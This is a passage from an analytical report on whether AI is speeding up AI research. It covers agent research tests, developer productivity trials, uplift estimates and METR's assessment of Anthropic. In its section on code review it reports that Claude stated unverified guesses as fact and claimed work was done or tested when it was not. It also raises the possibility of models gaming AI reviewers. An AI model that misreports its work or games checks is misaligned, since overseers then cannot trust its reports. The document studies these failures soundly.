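The 64% doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when they had gone wrong. As a check, it ran the same test on 127 other moments at which the researcher's next move was already strong. There the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Suppose, as a rough guide, that every decision belonged to one of these two groups and that both percentages applied to Mythos Preview. If a share $q$ of the decisions were detours, the model would do better overall only if

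$$0.64q + 0.20(1-q) > 0.5$$

which requires $q$ to be above 68%. Researchers as good as Anthropic's presumably don't go wrong in two decisions out of three.

The judge also had information about the detour that the researcher's step had led to, but nobody had carried out the model's suggestion, which might have led to a worse one. The test is more useful for comparing models with one another, as Anthropic intended, because every model was tested on the same moments and assessed by the same judge.

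### Questions from unpublished papers

All of these tests start from a goal that somebody else has set, and most have a score. To judge AI research that has no set goal or score, some developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences without telling the reviewers which ones were written by AI. One of three papers by Sakana's AI Scientist scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop in 2025.

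In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) regard acceptance by reviewers as weak evidence. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the ones that are accepted.

In mid-2026, researchers tried another method. They gave an AI agent the central question of each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026. Because the papers were still unpublished, the agent couldn't find the answers on the web. The people who wrote the papers had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge the agent's work in detail. One paper was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when new data differ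 from the training data of a model that works with tables.

Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credit for graphics processors, and access to the web and several AI reviewing tools. Its task was to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The authors graded the results as they would a conference submission:

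| Criterion | Personas paper | Tables paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents handled the engineering well. They searched the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix only one technical fault, a bug in the harness. In a survey Kirgis and colleagues ran beforehand, most collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The researchers who wrote the original papers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own, and each agent produced some minor findings of interest.

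The trouble started when the first ideas didn't work. Kirgis and colleagues identified five kinds of failure in the agents' logs:

- The agents misjudged what a good paper requires. They tested hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, then presented weak negative results as important findings.
- They did not solve problems creatively. When AI reviewers criticised an experiment, the agents usually added caveats or made a narrower claim instead of designing a better experiment.
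- They did not abandon a failing approach and start again. The agent with the tables question rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, and tried no fundamentally new one in the more than 100 hours that remained.
- They used their resources badly. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.
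- They lost track of their instructions. The agent with the personas question planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

One of the human graders, Viet Nguyen, called it "a huge leap" for the agent to conclude that no signal from inside a model could work after the few it tried had failed.

Kirgis and colleagues got much the same result when they gave the tables question to a different model and harness, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. This agent did better in finding a real-world dataset, but it again ran experiments too small to settle the question and made no new contribution. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days.

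Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which could have affected the study's design. But bias is unlikely to explain the rejections, because the agents' own AI reviewer didn't accept either paper in any of fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the same criticisms.

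The results may understate what the best AI could do at the time. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research. Both companies have since released stronger models.

### Work with a score and work without one

Anthropic's agents beat two researchers on an open problem in AI safety. A few months later, agents built on a newer Claude model worked on the NeurIPS questions and could not produce an acceptable paper. Both groups designed their own experiments, so that freedom cannot explain the difference. Anthropic's agents had a score showing whether each idea had worked, so they could drop bad ideas without having to recognise for themselves that they were bad. The other agents made poor decisions about what would count as progress, which they had to judge for themselves.

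The way companies train models helps explain this pattern. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) attributes much of the recent progress in code and mathematics to reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. He argues that better results on such problems don't imply that models are improving in the other ways self-improvement would require.

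AI systems improve quickly at executing research tasks because execution is easy to check. A computer can time thousands of versions of a training script and reward the fastest. Most research judgement gets far less feedback. A decision to spend six months on one line of research produces a single result, and nobody finds out what the alternatives would have produced. Training on such decisions would be slow and would often reward lucky choices.

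A smaller experiment by Kirgis and colleagues fits this explanation. After their pilot runs, they asked Fable 5 to improve the agents' harness. Fable 5 had only the logs of what had gone wrong. It gave too much weight to single examples and changed rules throughout the harness without addressing the main faults. AIDE² had done well at a similar job, but it had hidden data to show which rewrites helped.

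METR's newer tests show the same weakness. On an open-ended research task, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Whether judgement is a lasting barrier

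Anthropic accepts that people are still better at choosing problems, and that it is unclear whether current training methods can close the gap. But it argues that AI research depends less on this skill than critics think. Ideas as important as the transformer come years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Anthropic says Claude already does very well.

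The weak point of this argument is that incremental work needs judgement too. The agents given the NeurIPS questions failed because they made ordinary decisions badly, such as whether a dataset was large enough to support a conclusion and whether to give up on a method, not because they lacked an idea like the transformer. A company that scales up a system also has to decide which of the system's many faults matter and whether a fix has worked. But Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much of the work at leading companies resembles their two questions. If most of that work is improving well-defined measures, such as the cost of training, agents could speed up progress a great deal without becoming good at open-ended research.

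Anthropic goes further and says that AI would produce "compounding acceleration" even if it never acquired good judgement. People would spend their time on the small share of the work that sets direction, which Anthropic puts at less than 10%, and Claude would do the rest. If that share is 5%, Thorstad's bottleneck would limit a project to 20 times its original speed. That would be an enormous gain, but the acceleration would stop there unless AI took over part of that 5% or people learned to do it faster. Agents with poor judgement can also waste chips by running useless experiments as fast as they run useful ones.

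A stronger reply to the sceptics is that judgement may be another skill that models lack at first and later acquire. Anthropic compares it to explaining why a joke is funny, which models used to do badly. There is some evidence that models' judgement is improving. Their suggestions in the 129 research sessions got better within five months. Newsroom America reports that the best models' designs for new AI tests went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Kirgis and colleagues found that their agents did better when the model reasoned more before acting, although the same kinds of failure remained.

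The newest models still fall short on ordinary professional work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that scored highest on Epoch's capabilities index. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish, so we may not know for some time how fast models' judgement is improving.

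If AI can learn to recognise good research reliably before it can produce it, developers could use AI reviewers' verdicts as a reward and train judgement in much the same way as they train programming. The AI reviewers in the NeurIPS-question study identified most of the serious faults, though they listed them among many trivial ones and the agents gave all of them similar weight. But both papers in the study were bad, so the reviewers might reject everything. Developers could find out by giving them a mixture of good and bad papers. Even if a reviewer could tell good papers from bad, models trained against it might learn to write papers that it rates highly without doing better research.

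## How much AI speeds up the people who build it

People still direct the agents at AI companies, so the current pace of research depends heavily on how much more those people get done with AI. This researcher uplift is among the least certain figures in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation of whether self-improvement already sustains itself. One can estimate uplift by timing people with and without AI, asking them how much it helps, or counting what they produce. Estimates so far range from a slowdown to a fourfold gain.

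### A randomised trial of experienced developers

In the most careful test, METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had high standards for new contributions.

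Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each, and METR paid them $150 an hour. Because they defined the tasks before the coin flip, splitting the work into smaller pieces or padding the code when using AI could not make them look more productive.

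The researchers measured the change in completion time:

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI forbidden}} - 1$$

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

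Screen recordings suggest that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well, where they had less to gain from help.

Becker and colleagues warn against generalising the slowdown. AI might have helped the same developers a great deal on a small new project or in unfamiliar code, and the models they used are now long out of date. For interpreting later evidence, the developers' mistake about their own speed matters more than the slowdown itself. They could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer, but after dozens of hours with the tools they still thought AI sped them up when it slowed them down.

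### Why the trial became harder to run

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including 10 from the first, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports these results, with the speeds calculated from the changes in time:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
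| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both of the later intervals include zero, and METR thinks the estimates are probably too low. Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

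A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers hold back the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 10 hours by hand and 9 with AI, and ten more that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 300 hours to 110, a saving of 63%. If the developer submits only the first ten tasks, the trial will show a saving of 10%.

Agents also made time harder to measure, because a developer could work on one task while an agent ran on another. The lower pay of $50 an hour may also have discouraged some people from taking part. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers. With values chosen to favour AI, the estimated speedup rises from about 6% overall to 20%. The correction still relies on guesses about people and tasks that the trial never observed.

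METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer show by how much. One way around the problem is to give everyone the same task, as METR did in its later experiment comparing Claude Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, so that participants can't choose tasks that suit AI. The result then applies only to that task.

### What researchers say about their own speed

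In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would have with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and METR had shown that developers can overestimate their gains from AI. The company still finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster with AI.

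A person's speed can rise much more than the value of their work. Suppose a researcher with AI spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on core work that would have taken 45 hours without it, and the other 10 hours on charts and software tools that would have taken 115. All of this would have taken 160 hours without AI, so the researcher is four times as fast. But if the charts and tools are worth only as much as 15 hours of core work, the week produced the value of 60 hours of core work, or 1.5 times that of a 40-hour week without AI. Anthropic's question referred to projects people would have done anyway, which should exclude some of the extra work if respondents took that wording into account.

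Between February and April, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI increased their speed and the value of their work. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least tenfold gains in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

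METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have learned from the 2025 trial to distrust their impressions, or they may have overcorrected. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

Surveys can make AI look weaker too. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied heavily on a survey of 16 staff about Claude Opus 4.6. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, identifies several faults:

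- The lowest answer available covered every probability below 50%, so somebody who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as somebody who thought it was 45%.
- The survey's title and introduction told staff that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model had crossed a danger threshold, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".
- Five people initially gave higher answers. Anthropic followed up with them but not with the others, which could have discouraged answers that implied more risk.

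Anthropic then reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold, although one had never directly answered the question. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model automating research was very low, but it relied on other evidence. No standard adjustment will correct both this survey and the 130-person poll, because this survey's flaws probably made AI look less capable and the poll's flaws probably made it look more capable.

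### Greenblatt's lower estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts the fourfold figure. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he estimates an uplift of about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. He uses a demanding definition of uplift: how many times faster staff without AI would have to work at everything, including meetings and thinking, for the company to find this as good as keeping its AI.

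By that definition, a fourfold uplift would make Claude as useful as giving every employee four times as many working hours. Greenblatt thinks Anthropic employees who had considered the question in detail would answer closer to 1.5 than 4, though this figure is a guess and he says he has little confidence in it. He also objects that Anthropic had published almost nothing about how it asked the question. Anthropic later published the number of respondents and described more fully what it had asked.

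He also estimates what a fourfold uplift would do to AI progress if computing power for experiments stayed the same. In his model, research output rises with labour to the power 0.55, and better algorithms account for two-thirds of progress:

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 4^{0.55} + \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.75$$

With an uplift of 1.55, the same formula gives about 1.2. Anthropic agrees that faster researchers don't speed up progress by the same factor, but believes that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of around 40, roughly ten times what it observed. Greenblatt thinks about 5 would be enough. If he is right, it matters a great deal whether staff are 1.5 or 4 times as productive, because 4 is close to the uplift needed to double the pace.

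Anthropic's own follow-up is another reason to be cautious about first impressions. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, employees made several claims that it had independently produced a major research contribution. Anthropic found that each contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

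### More code per engineer

Counting output avoids relying on people's memories. Anthropic reports that by May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's main codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. On average, each engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

The share of code written by AI is weak evidence of how much AI speeds up engineers, since an engineer who has to specify a change in detail and check every line may save little time even if AI writes all of it. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI-written code can take more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote 47% more lines for each hour a task was forecast to take, but they worked more slowly.

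People also use AI to write code that would not otherwise have been worth writing. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic had put them off until they took little work, which suggests that it valued them less than four years of an engineer's other work.

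### Whether eightfold code implies twofold uplift

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that the code figures still imply a large uplift. He starts with a standard economic model of research output, $Y$:

$$Y = q_n^{\beta}\, q_o^{1-\beta}$$

Here $q_n$ is the amount of code, $q_o$ is the amount of everything else that researchers do, and $\beta$ is the share of their time that coding took before AI. His argument has three steps:

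1. Researchers produce eight times as much code, so $q_n$ rises by a factor of 8.
2. AI doesn't help with anything else, so $q_o$ stays the same. Kwa makes this assumption to keep the estimate low.
3. Research output therefore rises by a factor of $8^{\beta}$. If coding took half of researchers' time, that is $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.83.

The answer barely changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work. Suppose extra code is of little use without more thinking and planning. Researchers would then move time out of coding, and they could have produced eight times as much code only if AI had made them extremely fast at it. Most of their day would be free for other work. If extra code is a good substitute, they would spend more time coding, and a smaller speedup would account for the same output. Kwa works out the consequences for different elasticities of substitution, $\sigma$:

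| $\sigma$ | Speedup in coding needed | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

In a version where AI speeds up routine code more than important code, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

All these figures are valid only if a line of code is still about as useful as it was before AI. Kwa roughly estimates from METR's first trial that AI made developers' code 1.83 times as long. Dividing by that leaves 4.4 times as much code, and the more cautious version of his model then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. His colleague Nate Rush, who helped lead the trial, suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave about 2.5 times as much useful code and an uplift of about 1.6 in the simple model, almost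 the same as Greenblatt's guess.

The result also depends on the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding. Since $8^{1/3} = 2$, the uplift exceeds 2 only if that share was more than a third. Kwa chose a half because it was roughly the median answer when he asked people. He also assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that most benefits research, but some may write more code just because agents have made it fun.

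Kwa's best reply is that longer code probably explains little of the growth since late 2025, because AI already wrote most of the code by then and he doesn't think the newer models are much wordier. Code per person was 2.5 times its earlier level in late 2025, then 5.8 times and 8 times in the next two quarters. His central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5. The code figures make it hard to believe that AI gives Anthropic's researchers no uplift, but telling whether it is 1.6 or 2.5 would take better evidence of what the extra code is worth.

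### How OpenAI's researchers use agents

OpenAI has published more about how its researchers use AI than about how much faster it makes them. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes the coding model as OpenAI's first that was "instrumental in creating itself". Researchers used early versions to monitor and debug the training run, find patterns in the model's behaviour and propose fixes. Engineers used them to adapt the harness and trace faults. This work sped up the development of later versions, but OpenAI's staff chose the tasks, and the company did not estimate how much time the early versions saved.

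By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 worth of agent time a day, at the prices the company charges customers. The top tenth used more than $7,000. Use rose especially steeply from late July, and Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, guesses that staff gained access then to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

Agents across the research organisation ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Before June, they ran for less time than people worked. But running time is an input, so an agent that spends eight hours on a bad idea still adds a full day to the total.

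Other figures come closer to measuring results. OpenAI ran more experiments per active researcher in August than in any month since it began counting in January 2025, though it also had much more computing power by then. Researchers posted fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels, and one team stopped holding help sessions because fewer people came. Both changes suggest that agents now solve problems that used to hold people up.

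Researchers still had to help the agents. OpenAI found that over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI therefore doesn't expect the pace of research to rise as fast as its usage figures.

### When coding is no longer the slow step

Fast coding can run into Thorstad's bottleneck even within a single project. Suppose a project takes ten days: two for writing code, five for running experiments, two for checking the code and results, and one for deciding what to try. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project still takes 8.2 days. In general, if a step takes a share $p$ of the time and becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

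$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $s = 10$, the factor is about 1.22. If the AI also writes so much code that checking it takes an extra day, the factor falls to 1.09.

Faster coding may increase the researcher's output by more than it speeds up the project, because the researcher can start something else while the experiments run. The project originally needed five days of the researcher's own time, and faster coding cuts that to 3.2, so they could take on about 1.6 times as many projects if the checking took no longer and the company had enough chips for the extra experiments.

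This arithmetic assumes that every project needs the same mix of tasks as before. If that were true at Anthropic and coding had taken half of researchers' time, their output of code could not have doubled, however fast AI made coding. It rose eightfold, so either researchers have found ways to do more of their work through code, which supports Kwa's argument, or much of the extra code adds little.

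Anthropic says that human review of code is now a bottleneck, and developers outside AI companies have a similar problem. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data on 22,000 developers. Individuals were still getting more done in May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than their output.

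Reviewers can't safely skip checking, because models sometimes report things they haven't verified. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of the model by its staff. In 41 of them Claude stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as done or tested when it wasn't. While monitoring one software release, Claude reported no sign of errors because it had searched for only one kind, and it missed about 77,000 that had accumulated under another name. Such failures are uncommon, but people don't know in advance which reports contain them.

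AI can also take over some of the checking. An automated reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code, and the company calculates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. If automated reviewers became reliable enough to make checking ten times as fast too, the ten-day project would take 6.4 days, five of them spent running experiments.

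## Whether progress inside AI companies has accelerated

In the growth models, faster coding matters only if a company's AI models then improve faster. Researchers can check this without relying on self-reported productivity, by comparing how quickly new AI models improved before AI did much of the research with how quickly they improve now. The companies hold the best records for this comparison. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR examine some of its records, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI published parts of theirs.

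### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that they did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

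METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic had invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report. Anthropic's incentives were mixed, because investors like fast progress but the company had promised to treat very fast progress as a warning sign. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration, so they don't seem to have been looking for a dramatic result.

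They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true rate were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

### Where the figure of 1.9 comes from

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. An index of this kind estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. If model $m$ has capability $C_m$ and benchmark $b$ has difficulty $D_b$, the model's expected score is roughly

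$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Easy benchmarks separate weak models and hard ones separate strong models, so a single scale can cover several years.

METR fitted one line to the scores from before October 2025 and another to the scores since. The later line is 1.9 times as steep (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about as much progress in a year as it would have made in two at its old pace.

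The interval holds for only one way of analysing the data. Across the alternatives that METR tried, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 is probably an overestimate. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are, in which case 1.4 is a poor guide to what happened at Anthropic.

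The newest models are also the hardest to place on the scale, because few benchmarks are still difficult for them. With $\alpha_b = 1$, a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and one more unit of capability raises its score to 73%. A model three units above the difficulty scores 95%, and another unit raises its score only to 98%, a difference small enough that a few faulty questions can hide it.

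The estimate has risen as more models were included. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more about six weeks earlier, and later at about 1.7. With recent internal models, the estimate rose to 1.9.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If Anthropic is now improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times what it was. METR thought other factors had probably influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025.

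People were still running the research. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". The assessment is therefore evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but not that Anthropic has fully automated that research.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence that its staff had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, this included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is believable, because a rival that learned how much one kind of research had helped would know what to work on. But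 outsiders would need the estimates of algorithmic progress to separate the effect of AI from the effect of more chips or staff.

Seeing the evidence might not settle the matter either. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and METR reports that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it. The 80% figure is an informed judgement that could not have been routinely calculated from the data.

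Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, which is a weakness of any inspection that depends on the company's invitation.

### Anthropic's twofold threshold

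Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks contains a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains, the version in force since July 2026 has two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
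2. The cause is plausibly AI automating the research, and not faster growth in computation or other inputs.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR read the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the company did "exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems fair, because the gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

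This is why METR, in its companion review of the August report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. METR (2026) had criticized the same gap in the previous report, writing in May that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could fully automate it.

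Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already met it. Her reading is reasonable, but the measurements don't prove it. The threshold concerns overall capabilities, while METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks and has a confidence interval that includes values well below 2.

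### From doubled progress to tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra works out how much faster in three steps.

She begins with effective compute. Suppose algorithms supplied a share $s$ of its earlier growth, and training computation keeps growing at its old rate. To double the overall rate, algorithmic progress must become $m$ times as fast, where

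$$(1-s) + s\,m = 2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = 1 + \frac{1}{s}$$

If algorithms supplied two-thirds of the earlier progress, $m$ is 2.5, and if they supplied half, it is 3. Cotra estimates $m$ at about 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so that research output grows as the square root of labour when computing power is fixed. Under this assumption, making research 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

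Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. The human workforce grows at about its old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to hold the new pace. Suppose algorithmic efficiency used to grow 2.5-fold a year and has grown 2.5 times as fast for six months. Efficiency is now about twice what it would otherwise have been. If ideas get harder to find at the rate $\beta = 0.5$, the company needs twice as much labour as it did at the start, and the required uplift goes from about 6 to about 12. Cotra settles on "maybe" 10 and says that substantially more or less is plausible.

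She uses "tenfold uplift" to mean that researchers would do in one day what would otherwise take them ten. Having ten times as many staff would achieve much less, because large teams spend time coordinating and get in one another's way.

The calculation depends on these assumptions:

- Points on the capabilities index correspond to a constant percentage gain in effective compute, so a line twice as steep means growth twice as fast.
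- Training computation and computing power for experiments both grew no faster than before.
- AI caused all, or nearly all, of the acceleration.
- Extra labour can replace experiments as easily as the square-root formula implies.
- Twice the research input produces twice the rate of improvement, with no loss from duplicated work.

The result is very sensitive to the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it. The table assumes that algorithms supplied two-thirds of earlier progress and leaves out the growing difficulty of ideas:

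| Speed-up in capabilities | Share due to AI | Speed-up in algorithms due to AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 100% | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 1.9 | 80% | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 1.4 | 80% | 1.5 | 2.2 |

The lowest of these figures gives an uplift close to what Thomas Kwa inferred from Anthropic's code output. Cotra points out that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models, which fits her estimate, but people have overestimated their own gains from AI before. Anthropic had earlier believed that doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 40, while Ryan Greenblatt had thought 5 would be enough. If Anthropic was right, METR's result would require an uplift far above 12, so either Anthropic's estimate was too high or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

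The assessment is also evidence about the compute bottleneck. In the stricter formula for combining labour with experiments, where the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, even unlimited labour can only double the research input, so AI labour alone could never make algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast. If AI did double Anthropic's overall pace, the bottleneck must be milder than that, at least for now. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details.

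### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind has similar tools and a great deal of computing power, but in October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computation and organisational investment.

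A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in the sense of AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains. The News International covered the interview in November.

Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI to keep improving at the same rate. AI could then be a major factor in progress even though progress had not sped up. The gains he had in mind may also have come after the October data. But an executive's remark in an interview is much weaker evidence than an index measured over several years, and he gave no figure for how much AI had contributed.

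The October report is therefore evidence against the idea that every company whose AI writes most of its code will progress faster. It is weaker evidence against METR's finding, because Anthropic may use its models more heavily in research, or for different parts of it. A proper comparison of the two companies would require the same benchmarks and dates for both.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI published a measure that doesn't depend on benchmarks at all. In Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist argues that developers should track how well a base model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes next at position $i$, its average loss over $N$ tokens is

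$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i$$

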